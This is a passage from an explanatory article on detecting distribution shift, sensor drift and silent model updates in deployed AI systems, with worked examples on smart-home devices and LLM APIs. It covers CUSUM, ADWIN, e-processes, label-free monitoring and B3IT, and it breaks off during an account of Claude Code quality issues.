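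Detection speed matters when the device is moving. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (November 2026), Almansour and Tonguz compared three open-source detection tools on aerial photographs to test what might work on a drone. They trained image classifiers on one collection of scenes and then gave them scenes from two others. The shift lowered the smallest classifier's accuracy from 98% to 84% on one of the new collections.

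Two of the tools, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, compare a window of recent images with reference data. Detection generally improved as the window grew from 16 to 64 images. Alibi-Detect's Cramér-von Mises test, which is similar to KS but sums the squared gaps between distributions instead of taking the largest gap, worked well even with 16 images. NannyML's Hellinger distance detected few shifts with small windows. These detection rates were measured only on shifted windows, so they don't show how often a method would flag windows without a shift.

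PyTorch-OOD, the third tool, scores each image separately. With the smallest classifier, its methods took 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds per image but separated old scenes from new ones poorly, scoring 0.71 to 0.77 on the scale where 0.5 is guessing. When set to a 95% true-positive rate, they had false-positive rates of 83% to 88%, so a company couldn't reasonably act on a single alarm.

For the window methods, the software and hardware affected speed as much as the statistics did. The same KS test ran faster in Alibi-Detect than in NannyML, and Alibi-Detect's MMD test, which ran on a graphics processor, was faster than the tests that ran on an ordinary processor. Almansour and Tonguz used a machine with an NVIDIA T4, a data-center graphics card that few drones could carry. Their timings also leave out the wait for enough images to fill a window, which in a home is nearly all of the delay. The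 chicken-coop camera takes a snapshot every five minutes, so it needs 80 minutes to collect 16 images and more than five hours to collect 64. Pooling images from many homes fills a window in seconds, but a fault in one camera is then hard to detect among thousands of working ones.

### A failing sensor or a changed world

A large distance between two weeks of temperature readings could come from a cold spell or a bad thermometer. *Not all those who drift are lost* (Hurst, Kalinichev and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two causes of bad readings: environmental drift, in which something other than the measured quantity affects the sensor, and sensor drift, in which the sensor itself changes. A humidity sensor whose output rises because the room got warmer has environmental drift and will recover when the room cools, but a sensor that has drifted with age won't recover.

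Errors large enough to matter are common in cheap sensors. Yun, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Sensor Calibration for Indoor Air Quality Monitoring*, recorded data at five spots in one university laboratory for six months. The cheap thermometers averaged between 0.5 and 2.3 °C above the more expensive ones beside them, so no single correction would have fixed them all. (Yun and colleagues classed sensors as "reference" by price, so some of the gap may be the reference's own error.)

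Slow drift is especially hard to detect. A thermometer that gains 0.1 °C a month is 2 °C wrong after 20 months. If the hub compares each month with the one before, drift adds only 0.1 °C to the Wasserstein distance, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in the weather. The model's text also stays fluent, so "The living room is a comfortable 20 degrees" reads equally well when the room is at 18.

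The problem is worse if that thermometer controls the heating. The thermostat heats the room until the sensor reports 21, so the readings stay near 21 while the room settles at 19. KS, Wasserstein distance and PSI all stay close to zero because the distribution of readings barely changes. The drift is visible in other data, since the heating runs less than expected for the weather and a second sensor in the room shows it getting colder.

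Season is the easiest alternative explanation to check. The company can compare this January with last January, or estimate the effect of the weather directly. *Validation and Correction of PM2.5 Mass Concentrations*, a two-year test of consumer air monitors in Colorado, did this with an equation for each monitor's error:

error = a + b × humidity + c × temperature + d × time

The coefficient d is the drift that remains after allowing for humidity and temperature. The test had reference instruments for calculating the error, but homes rarely have them. If a second household sensor replaces the reference, the equation can show that the two sensors are drifting apart but not which one is wrong.

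Neighboring sensors can help settle that. *WeatherReal* (2024), a benchmark for weather models, compares each weather station with up to eight others in different directions. In one case, a sudden change in pressure looked like a fault, but all eight neighbors showed the same pattern, so the check would have accepted the reading. A study of home weather stations around Melbourne, included in FOSS4G (2025), a conference on open-source mapping, used a similar "buddy check". This works for outdoor sensors, but neighboring homes may be kept at different temperatures, so it is better to compare indoor sensors within the same home.

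Comparing a sensor with its neighbors won't reveal drift that they all share. In *Evaluation of Low-Cost CO2 Sensors Using Reference Instruments and Standard Gases*, three sensors all drifted downward over a year, by as much as 24.4 parts per million. Comparing them with one another would have made each seem more accurate than it was. By contrast, *Long-Term Assessment of a Set of CO2 Concentration Sensors* found that the spread between sensors in a working office grew from 19 to 101 parts per million over several years, which a comparison would have revealed. Sensors from a single production batch will probably share some drift.

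A sensor's age is also a poor guide to how far it has drifted. *Long-Term Monitoring of Fresco Paintings in the Cathedral of Valencia (Spain)* reports negligible drift in five humidity probes recalibrated after four years, although the manufacturer's figure allowed for about two percentage points. *Time-series dataset of air temperature, fruit surface temperature and humidity* reports that humidity readings in the nearly saturated air used to calibrate sensors for an apple store were still drifting by half a percentage point a day after 48 hours. A sensor in a steamy bathroom may therefore need checking long before an older one in a bedroom.

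Calibration, which compares a sensor with a known value, is the only direct test. Hurst and colleagues call it the only cure for drift, but they show how to do less of it. They fitted a curve through a sensor's past calibrations to estimate its current error, which reduced the mean squared error of dissolved-oxygen sensors by more than 20% on average. Calibrating the most uncertain sensors more often, without increasing the total number of calibrations, reduced the error by up to another 15.7%. A home-device company can't send technicians to 100,000 homes, but it could post a reference thermometer to the few hundred where two sensors' readings have diverged most.

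Some methods try to correct sensor drift without a known value to compare against. Ali, Bocharnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Sensor-Induced Distribution Drift with Wasserstein Adversarial Learning*, searched for the correction that makes new data match old data as closely as possible. Their method recovered the aging of individual cells in a simulated particle detector, but it relies on the detector receiving the same mix of particles before and after the cells age. Conditions in a home don't stay the same in this way, so the method could remove the effect of a cold winter from the data as if it were sensor drift.

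### Whether a shift makes outputs worse

A company may rule out a faulty sensor and find that people are making different requests. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied how such a change affects a model's answers. Their framework, LENS, uses conversations that people had with OpenAI's chatbots between April 2023 and May 2024. They grouped the English prompts by date, type of user and place, and built 192 settings in which a model trained on one group is tested on prompts from another. For example, a model trained on prompts from Tokyo might be tested on prompts from California. In all, they trained 81 models on 4.68 million prompts.

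In each setting, a second model trained on the new group answered the same 100 prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The model from the old setting lost 73% of these comparisons on average. An answer can lose to a better one and still be correct, so this does not mean that accuracy fell by 73%. The individual results also vary widely, as the table shows. Similarity is the MAUVE score, which compares how two sets of prompts are distributed across clusters of embeddings. Random samples of the same data scored 0.96 on average.

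| What changed | Similarity | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Two equally good models that tied 16% of the time would each lose 42%, so the older models in the first row did only slightly worse than even. Longer gaps in time brought larger shifts and more losses. Across the rows, though, the distance predicts the loss rate poorly. Prompts differed less between user groups than over time, but the loss rate was twice as high. This may be partly because the rival's training data in the time settings also covered the earlier months, which made the two models more alike.

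The results probably apply best to companies that train a small model on their own customers' requests. Seegmiller and Preum used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and trained each on a narrow group of prompts. A thermostat maker that rents a large general-purpose model might see a much smaller effect.

Measures of change in images also need to be interpreted with caution. Guan and Zhou tested a model that detects tumors in microscope images at two hospitals whose scanners differed from those that produced the reference data. Images from both hospitals had shifted by about 25 times the ordinary variation, as measured by MMD and Wasserstein distance. The model's score for separating tumors from normal tissue, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, fell by about 0.25 at one hospital. It rose slightly at the other, even though that hospital's shift was twice as large as the first hospital's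 when measured by Mahalanobis distance.

The road-traffic study by Bishi and colleagues used data closer to that of ordinary devices. They tested two pretrained forecasting models on data from 1,248 road sensors across nine shifts, such as weekday to weekend and rush hour to off-peak. In seven of the nine, the forecasts held up or improved. Quiet roads differ greatly from busy ones but are easier to predict. However, one model's error rose by 29% at weekends in a data set where the weekend shift had the lowest Wasserstein distance of the three shifts tested.

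Bishi and colleagues also explain why the Wasserstein distance can grow while the measured error stays the same. The forecasters subtract the average of the recent readings before predicting and add it back afterward. If every reading rises by b, the forecast also rises by b, so the error doesn't change, but the distance grows by as much as b. An LLM's error isn't guaranteed to stay the same, but the LLM may ignore the reading altogether. In tests that set users' statements against correct sensor data, *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) found that sensor readings given as numbers had almost no influence on the models' decisions. A shift in such readings would then leave both right and wrong answers unchanged.

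Companies still use input measures because they seldom have the right answers to check a model's outputs against. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) says practitioners use these measures as stand-ins for performance, even though they correlate only weakly with actual losses. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) warns that shift detectors raise false alarms over harmless changes.

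Even a finding of "no harm" depends on what the company compares the output with. In the traffic study, a constant offset doesn't increase the error because the same sensor supplies both the input and the correct answer. A home thermometer that reads 2 °C too high would pass the same test because the forecast would match its next reading, but the family would still be cold. A measured shift in a home's data is a good reason to check the outputs there, preferably against a different thermometer.

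## Deciding when a change deserves an alarm

A hub that compares batches of readings every night produces a new distance each time, and the company has to decide which ones to act on. If it runs a significance test each day and raises an alarm whenever the result would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, it will eventually raise false alarms. That threshold works for a single test, but if nothing changes and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n days is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 51% after two weeks, 79% after 30 days and 99% after 90. Farran (2026) reaches the same conclusion about a year of daily checks in *When Your Model Stops Working*.

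In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) measured how often repeated testing raises false alarms when monitoring an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs. The judge kept rescoring items that people had already scored, and Li tested for changes in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones. Following what the paper calls industry practice, Li ran a test at the 5% significance level on a window of recent scores each time a new score arrived. In streams without a change, the test raised false alarms in 75% of streams on one data set and 67% on another, although each stream held only about 240 of these scores. In streams with a change, 16 of 60 alarms on the first data set came before the change.

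Average run length and detection delay describe a monitor better than a significance level does. The average run length is the average number of observations before a false alarm, and the detection delay is the time between the start of a change and the alarm. A stricter alarm threshold lengthens both. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, treat them as the equivalents of the two kinds of error in an ordinary statistical test. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to LLMs, raising an alarm the first time a running statistic crosses a threshold, and links the idea to a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page.

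### Adding up small deviations

Page's method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), adds up deviations from the baseline instead of judging each day separately:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − m − k)

Here x_t is the newest measurement, m is the baseline average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum starts at zero, and the alarm goes off when it exceeds a threshold h. On most normal days x_t is below m + k, so the sum falls back. It can't go below zero, so months of good readings don't accumulate and hide a later fault.

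Suppose the living room has two thermometers and the hub records their average difference each day. The difference is normally 0.2 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, and the company wants to know if it rises by another 0.2 °C. A common choice is to set k at half that rise, or 0.1 °C, and h at five standard deviations, or 1.0 °C. In the table, one thermometer starts reading about 0.3 °C too high on day 5.

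| Day | Difference (x) | x − m − k | Sum (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on the fifth day of the fault. No single difference is more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so testing each day alone against the usual limit of three would have missed the fault. To catch a fall as well, the hub needs a second sum that runs in the other direction.

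The documentation for SAS, a statistics package, describes how to choose h and k to get the desired average run lengths with and without a shift. If the daily differences are independent and follow a bell curve, the settings above give a false alarm about every 930 days and detect a rise of 0.2 °C in about ten. Lowering h to 0.8 cuts the delay to about eight days but causes a false alarm every 11 months.

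Because m stays fixed, CUSUM can also catch slow sensor drift that month-to-month comparisons miss. If one thermometer's reading drifts up by 0.1 °C a month, the average difference passes m + k after a month, and the sum then grows faster each day. Ignoring daily noise, the sum crosses h on about day 55, when the error is still below 0.2 °C.

Results depend heavily on the detector's settings. Farran ran Page-Hinkley, a method closely related to CUSUM, with a software library's default settings, and it raised false alarms in 99.6% of simulated streams. Li first tuned the same method on 60 streams without a change, which kept false alarms to 8% on the first data set and 3% on the second. But the tuned version detected a real, subtle change in the judge in only 8% of streams on the first data set and 40% on the second.

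### Adaptive windows and bets

A company may not know in advance how quickly a change will come. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced ADWIN, which keeps a window of recent values and splits it at different points into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ too much, ADWIN drops the older one. The window therefore shrinks after a change and grows while nothing changes, and a longer window lets ADWIN detect smaller differences.

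For n values between 0 and 1, with n₀ in the older part and n₁ in the newer, the simplest version drops the older part if the averages differ by more than

√(½ (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) ln(4n/δ))

where δ limits the chance of a false alarm at each step. Suppose the hub records 1 when a resident reverses a command and 0 otherwise. With 2,000 older commands, 500 newer ones and δ = 0.002, the gap must exceed 0.14, so a reversal rate of 5% would have to reach 19%. A refined version that takes the variance into account is more sensitive.

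An e-process limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the monitor. It behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one unit and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the bets are fair or unfavorable, and the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A monitor that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often anyone checks it.

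Suppose residents of a home normally reverse 5% of commands, and a gambler bets that the rate has risen to 10%. Each reversal multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.10/0.05 = 2, and each accepted command multiplies it by 0.90/0.95 ≈ 0.947. At the normal rate, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. If the rate doubles, the wealth typically passes 20 after about 145 commands.

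Li's e-process raised false alarms in 3% of the streams without a change, and on the first data set it detected each of three changes in the judge 97% of the time. The median delay was 498 items for the smallest change, 370 for a larger one and 120 for the largest. The judge rescored a human-scored item once every five items, so the median delay of 498 items corresponds to about 100 comparisons.

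A method can have a guarantee on false alarms and still be slower than another at detecting a change. Farran compared ADWIN with an e-process on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 readings before a change and 2,500 after. ADWIN raised false alarms in 0.9% of streams and the e-process in 3.8%. ADWIN detected a sudden change after an average of 27 readings, compared with 77 for the e-process. When the change began in part of the input range and spread, the delays were 115 readings for ADWIN and 1,919 for the e-process. But these streams were short, since a thermometer that reports every minute produces 2,500 readings in less than two days. ADWIN's guarantee applies to each window, so its false alarms can accumulate over a longer stream.

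Conformal martingales use similar bets, but on ranks. The monitor scores how unusual each observation is and ranks that score among the earlier ones. If the observations are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, every rank is equally likely. After a change, the new scores cluster at certain ranks, and a gambler who bets on those ranks makes money.

### Daily cycles and correlated readings

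Readings from a home are rarely exchangeable. If the baseline covers only noon to 10 p.m., readings taken after the heating goes down for the night will rank among the coldest, and the wealth will grow until the alarm goes off. The drop in temperature is real, but it happens every night. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, make a similar objection to conformal methods in hospitals, where data are correlated over time, within sites and through treatment. Farran warns that such patterns may also increase false alarms from his e-process, which he tested only on streams that were stable before the change.

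Correlation also means that a data set holds less information than its size suggests. If the correlation between neighboring readings is r and decays exponentially with time, n readings give about as much information about their average as n(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent ones. With r = 0.99, a day's 1,440 readings are equivalent to about seven independent readings. A CUSUM tuned for 1,440 independent readings would raise false alarms constantly.

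The hub can reduce the problem by using one figure per day or by comparing each hour with the same hour on earlier days. It can also predict the temperature from the weather and heating, then monitor only the prediction error. Errors from consecutive days may still be correlated during a cold spell, so the company should run last winter's records through the monitor and count the alarms before relying on a calculated run length.

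Some changes are lasting but harmless. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) tested a case in which new data on medical spending were easier to predict than the old. The model's prediction ranges contained the true value more often than required, but a standard conformal martingale raised an alarm anyway. Their version, which gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new inputs, did not raise one.

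WATCH also runs a second martingale on the inputs alone. If both martingales rise, the inputs have moved too far for the method to adjust. If only the main one does, the likely cause is concept drift, such as the new baby in the cold bedroom. On the spending data, WATCH detected concept drift after an average of 116 observations, compared with 537 for a method that tracked errors directly under a comparable limit on false alarms. But WATCH needs the right answer for every observation. (Prinster and colleagues later corrected its main theorem, which had left out an assumption about how new data depend on the order of past data. They report that the correction doesn't affect the experiments.)

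Whoever reviews an alarm also needs context to work out its cause. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, give the example of a shopping site where visits from younger users suddenly drop. The cause could be a harmless marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers, a rival's sale that has changed users' behavior, or a broken data feed, and a reviewer can't tell which from the statistics alone. A home-device company could provide similar context by showing a dated list of firmware releases, model updates, cold spells and public holidays beside the alarm.

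### False alarms across the fleet

A false-alarm rate that seems low for one home can be far too high for 100,000. In the example fleet, testing each home daily with a 1% false-alarm rate gives 1,000 false alarms a day. Even the CUSUM that gives one false alarm per home every 930 days would produce about 108 a day across the fleet. A rate of one in ten million per home per day would give the whole fleet one false alarm every 100 days.

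That strictness slows detection. Suppose a fault raises a home's daily figure by three standard deviations. The 1% test has a 75% chance of detecting it on the first day. The strict test has a 1.4% chance each day, so the average wait is about 72 days. A CUSUM tuned to that size of fault, with the same false-alarm rate, would take about four days because it adds up the evidence. (These figures assume independent, bell-shaped daily data.)

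Pooling homes by device model or region reduces both the noise and the number of tests. Five device models spread evenly over eight regions make 40 groups of 2,500 homes. A daily 1% test on each group gives about two false alarms every five days, compared with 1,000 a day when each home is tested separately. Averaging over 2,500 independent homes also cuts the noise to a fiftieth of that in one home. A firmware fault that shifts every home's readings by a fifth of a standard deviation would be invisible in any single home, but the shift would be ten times the noise in the group average.

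Homes share weather, though, so their readings are correlated. If the correlation between any two homes is 0.01, the noise in the average can't fall below a tenth of one home's noise, however many homes the company adds. The same fault is then only about twice as large as the noise. The company can remove much of the effect of shared weather by comparing one thermostat model with the others in the same region on the same day.

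Pooling can also hide a fault that affects few homes. At three sampling rates, Li's single monitor for all topics never detected a mild drop in quality confined to one topic, but separate monitors for each topic did. The company therefore needs monitors for individual homes as well as for groups.

One way to run so many monitors is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. Dolin and colleagues recommend two methods: SAFFRON, which handles tests that arrive one after another, and e-BH, which uses the wealth from e-processes. To keep the false discovery rate at or below q across N homes with e-BH, the company sorts the homes by wealth from highest to lowest and finds the largest i for which the i-th home has a wealth of at least N/(i × q). It then raises an alarm for the top i homes.

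With N = 100,000 and q = 10%, a single faulty home needs a wealth of one million to trigger an alarm. If 200 homes show evidence at once, each needs only 5,000. In the earlier example of reversed commands, this lower threshold shortens the typical delay from about 670 commands to 410. The method allows for correlation between homes, but it can't correct an e-process whose wealth grows at nightfall when nothing is wrong. It also makes an isolated fault slow to detect, so door locks should have their own monitor and a separate allowance for false alarms.

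### The case for guarantees in digital health

Dolin and colleagues argue that such guarantees should be standard for AI in healthcare. They cite a review that found post-release monitoring plans for only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They say clinicians often check performance manually and irregularly, so a decline may harm patients before anyone notices it.

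Their proposal has two stages. The first tests whether the data have changed since before release. If they have, the second tests whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance τ chosen in advance:

M₀ − M₁ > τ

M₀ is the performance score before release and M₁ is the score afterward. If the drop from M₀ to M₁ exceeds the tolerance τ, the company looks for the patient groups most affected and collects more correct answers for those groups. The tolerance is the most useful part of this method for a large fleet, because even a trivial change is statistically significant there.

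The method's weak point is that it needs a supply of right answers, or labels, both to measure M₁ and to run the proposed test for concept drift. A company that ran only the input test in the first stage would never reach the second stage for the home with the new baby. The tests also compare two batches and assume that the data within each are independent, so a company that repeats them daily still has to limit how many false alarms accumulate.

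Dolin and colleagues' framework covers only models that make predictions, such as a diagnosis or a risk score. They acknowledge that it doesn't yet cover generative models, whose prompts drift and whose outputs vary at random, may contain invented facts, and can influence later data.

Zhou and colleagues have since extended sequential tests to generated text. Before each new item arrives, their monitor uses past items to guess what has changed, either by training a classifier on embeddings or by having an LLM propose yes-or-no questions. It then bets that the guess will hold for the next item. In their experiments, a calibration set of 30 earlier items was enough to control false alarms. The formal guarantee, however, holds only as that set grows, and it assumes the items are independent.

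A test of the monitor at a San Francisco hospital system used clinical notes drafted by an AI and edited by doctors, from the 60 days before and after a known model update. The adaptive monitors detected the change faster than monitors with a fixed measure. The questions showed that doctors were restructuring notes and removing irrelevant content less often. Many of the doctors said the update had improved the notes, so the alarm had flagged an improvement.

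### Detecting harm without the right answers

A company would prefer to be alerted only to changes that make outputs worse, without paying people to label those outputs. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), a doctoral thesis, describes this as impossible without further assumptions. In the home with the new baby, for example, the readings and commands can stay the same while the right response changes.

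*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* describes a method called D3M, which assumes that a model is less reliable where slightly different versions of it disagree. Engineers train a classifier whose last layer represents a range of plausible models. For each batch of data, they sample many versions from it, measure how often each disagrees with the main model and record the highest disagreement rate. The method raises an alarm if a new batch has a higher rate than 90% of normal batches.

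With 50 unlabeled examples, D3M detected harmful shifts in 69% of trials on heart-disease records, 74% on photographs and 99% on tissue images. With ten examples, it detected them in 38%, 40% and 89%. The heart-disease results varied widely between runs, and D3M detected those shifts less often with 20 examples than with ten. It raised few false alarms on hospital records where model performance had barely changed over time.

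D3M doesn't need its training data after release, so it could run on a hub that already runs the classifier. But a company that rents an LLM can't retrain the model's last layer. The 10% false-alarm rate applies to each batch, so if every home in the example fleet ran the test each night, the company would get about 10,000 false alarms a day.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) presents a sequential method for monitoring models that keep adjusting to new data. It replaces the true error with a stand-in that needs no labels, but checking whether the stand-in is suitable does require labels. According to the paper, the method may raise alarms too slowly for settings where a late alarm does much more harm than a false one.

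Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, compared that label-free method with their own, which uses a few labels. At each step, their method takes one example with a true label and 15 without. A second model guesses the missing labels, and the true labels are used to correct the average bias in its guesses. In a test with increasingly noisy images, the error passed the permitted limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method using only the true labels raised one at about step 800. The label-free method raised no alarm during the test.

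They also monitored an LLM that answered questions, which they made harder from step 200. The error passed the limit at step 280. Their alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 using true labels alone, so the 15 extra examples per step brought the alarm forward by only about 30 steps. A better labeling model helped more. The average alarm came at step 450 with GPT-4.1 and at step 509 with a small Qwen model.

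This method tracks the average error since monitoring began, so a long period of low error can hide a recent rise. Suppose a model has a 5% error rate for 300 days, then a 10% rate, and the company tolerates an average of 7%. The average doesn't pass 7% until 200 days after the change, and the alarm comes even later. Restarting the average each month would shorten the wait, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

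## Detecting changes in the model itself

A thermostat maker can check a model for changes by sending it the same prompt every night with the same settings. If the answers differ by more than chance, the model or the software that serves it has changed. The maker can't hold weather, sensors and residents constant, which complicates any alarm about incoming data, but they don't affect this comparison.

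A company that rents its model needs such tests because it can learn little from the model's name. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer dated or versioned names, and five document that customers can pin their product to one version. Only two publish which versions their general names, or aliases, currently refer to. DeepSeek has offered the alias "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has replaced the model behind it several times. None of the nine publishes anything that would let a customer verify which model is answering.

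Pinning is still worthwhile because it protects the product from planned replacements. But a provider can still change a safety filter, the routing of requests or the precision of the weights without changing the name. Six of the nine have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or certain competitive uses, which may discourage outside testing, so a device maker should read its contract before it starts testing.

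### Fixed test prompts

The simplest test is a fixed set of prompts with known right answers. For the example fleet, one prompt might combine "It's chilly in here" with a living-room reading of 17.2, and the model would pass only if it sent a command to the living-room thermostat. Another might ask the model to unlock the front door for a voice outside. The company runs the set every night, with the same account and instructions as the product, and counts the passes.

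The set has to be larger than most people would guess. Suppose the model normally passes 95% of the prompts. With 100 prompts, the difference between two nights has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points when nothing has changed, so a real drop to 92% would be lost in the noise. Detecting that drop 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, takes about 1,050 prompts a night if the two runs are independent. (Repeating the same prompts probably lowers the number somewhat, because a hard prompt is hard on both nights.)

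Another 1,050 calls a day would add 0.005% to the volume of a company that already makes 20 million. Cost is a bigger obstacle for outsiders who want to monitor many models. DailyBench, a public project, ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*).

### Log-probability tracking

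Before a model writes each token, it assigns a probability to every possible token. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, which carry more information than the text. Suppose the two most likely first words had average log probabilities of −0.5 and −1.2 last week, and −0.7 and −0.9 this week. The first word's probability fell from 61% to 50%, and the second's rose from 30% to 41%. With the randomness setting at zero, the model would probably still write the same first word, so anyone comparing only the text would see no change.

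Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token and record the log probabilities. These vary slightly between identical requests because servers process several customers' requests together and use different graphics processors. The method therefore averages each token's log probability over several requests and calculates the average absolute difference between the old and new averages:

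S = (1/n) × sum over n tokens of |old average − new average|

In the example above, S = (0.2 + 0.3)/2 = 0.25. To check whether this is unusual, the method pools the old and new responses, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, and counts how often the groups differ by at least this much.

The researchers compared this with two older methods on 290 altered copies of five small models. They made the copies by training the models a little further, deleting some weights or adding noise. The score is the one used earlier for classifiers, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The costs are for hourly checks at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

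| Method | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| MMD between sets of 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |

They then tracked 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months. They flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Even with that strict rule, they found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None was at the 19 OpenAI endpoints, and 34 involved models with public weights, which a customer might expect to be the most stable.

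Nobody confirmed these changes. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The method also requires providers to return log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so.

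### B3IT and nearly tied words

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a method that needs only the words of the model's answer. The method, B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), uses prompts for which two words are nearly tied as the most likely first word of the answer. With the randomness setting at zero, a model normally gives the same first word every time. If two words are tied, rounding and small variations in the computation decide between them, so both appear when the prompt is repeated. A tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the words stops appearing.

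As the randomness setting approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for detecting a small change to the weights falls to zero if the model has a single most likely next word, but grows without limit if two or more words are exactly tied for most likely. Most prompts are therefore useless for this test, but the few that produce ties are extremely sensitive to small changes in the weights.

The few prompts that can produce different first words are easy to find. B3IT sends very short random prompts three times each and keeps any whose responses start with different words. It then samples each of these prompts 50 times to set a baseline. Later checks use five prompts with three samples each.

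If two words are equally likely, all three samples give the same word in 1/4 of checks, so the other word is missing even though nothing has changed. With five such prompts, at least one has a missing word in 76% of checks, which makes an alarm on any missing word useless. All five have a missing word in only one check in 1,024. An alarm that required this would still go off falsely eight or nine times a year with hourly checks. Requiring the same result twice in a row reduces false alarms to about one in 120 years, if the samples are independent.

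B3IT uses a graded version of this rule. For each prompt, it calculates the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each word's old and new shares. It then averages this distance over the prompts. When two words are exactly tied, the distance averages 0.25 if nothing has changed, 0.5 if the model now returns only one of them, and 1 if a new word replaces both. On live services, the researchers counted a change only if the distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more.

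Daily sampling of 53 endpoints over 23 days found persistent changes at eight. Hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year. One change matched a public record that the host Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. Two others may have been similar swaps of a DeepSeek model, and the remaining five are unexplained.

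The figure of eight out of 53 can't be generalized to the whole market, because the sample included only inexpensive endpoints for which a first search had found a nearly tied prompt. A later search found at least one such prompt for 78% of 131 endpoints. Models that reason before they answer are harder to test, because the customer may have to pay for reasoning tokens to see a first word. The test could not be used on two endpoints that hid the reasoning.

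### Why Anthropic's own tests missed faults

A provider can miss faults even when a model runs on its own servers. In August and September 2025, three bugs made some answers from Anthropic's Claude models worse. Anthropic's incident notice *Model output quality* (2025) dates one of them from 5 August to 4 September. It affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but its effect grew from 29 August. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), a routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. A badly configured group of servers corrupted outputs as three models generated them, and a compiler bug affected a fourth model, Claude Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks.

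Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and the bugs caused different symptoms on each, so the complaints didn't point to one cause. Anthropic said its evaluations missed the problem because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A test that grades the finished answer won't detect a mistake that the model corrects along the way. With a connected door lock, however, a mistaken unlock command takes effect before the model can correct it. Anthropic's privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations, and the company said detailed user reports helped it find the bugs.

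B3IT might not have done better. If 16% of requests reached faulty servers that always chose the first of the two tied words, that word's share would rise from 50% to 58%, but the chance that three samples agree would rise only from 25% to 27%. A small daily sample detects a replaced model well but often misses a fault that affects only part of the traffic. To detect such a fault, the device maker needs many more samples, preferably spread across the day and every region where it has customers.

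The 2026 case had nothing to do with the weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, traces complaints about its coding tool to three changes in the product around the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. It told users about the change, then reversed it on 7 April after they complained.
- On 26 March, it released a change that was meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so the model kept working without a record of why it had made earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
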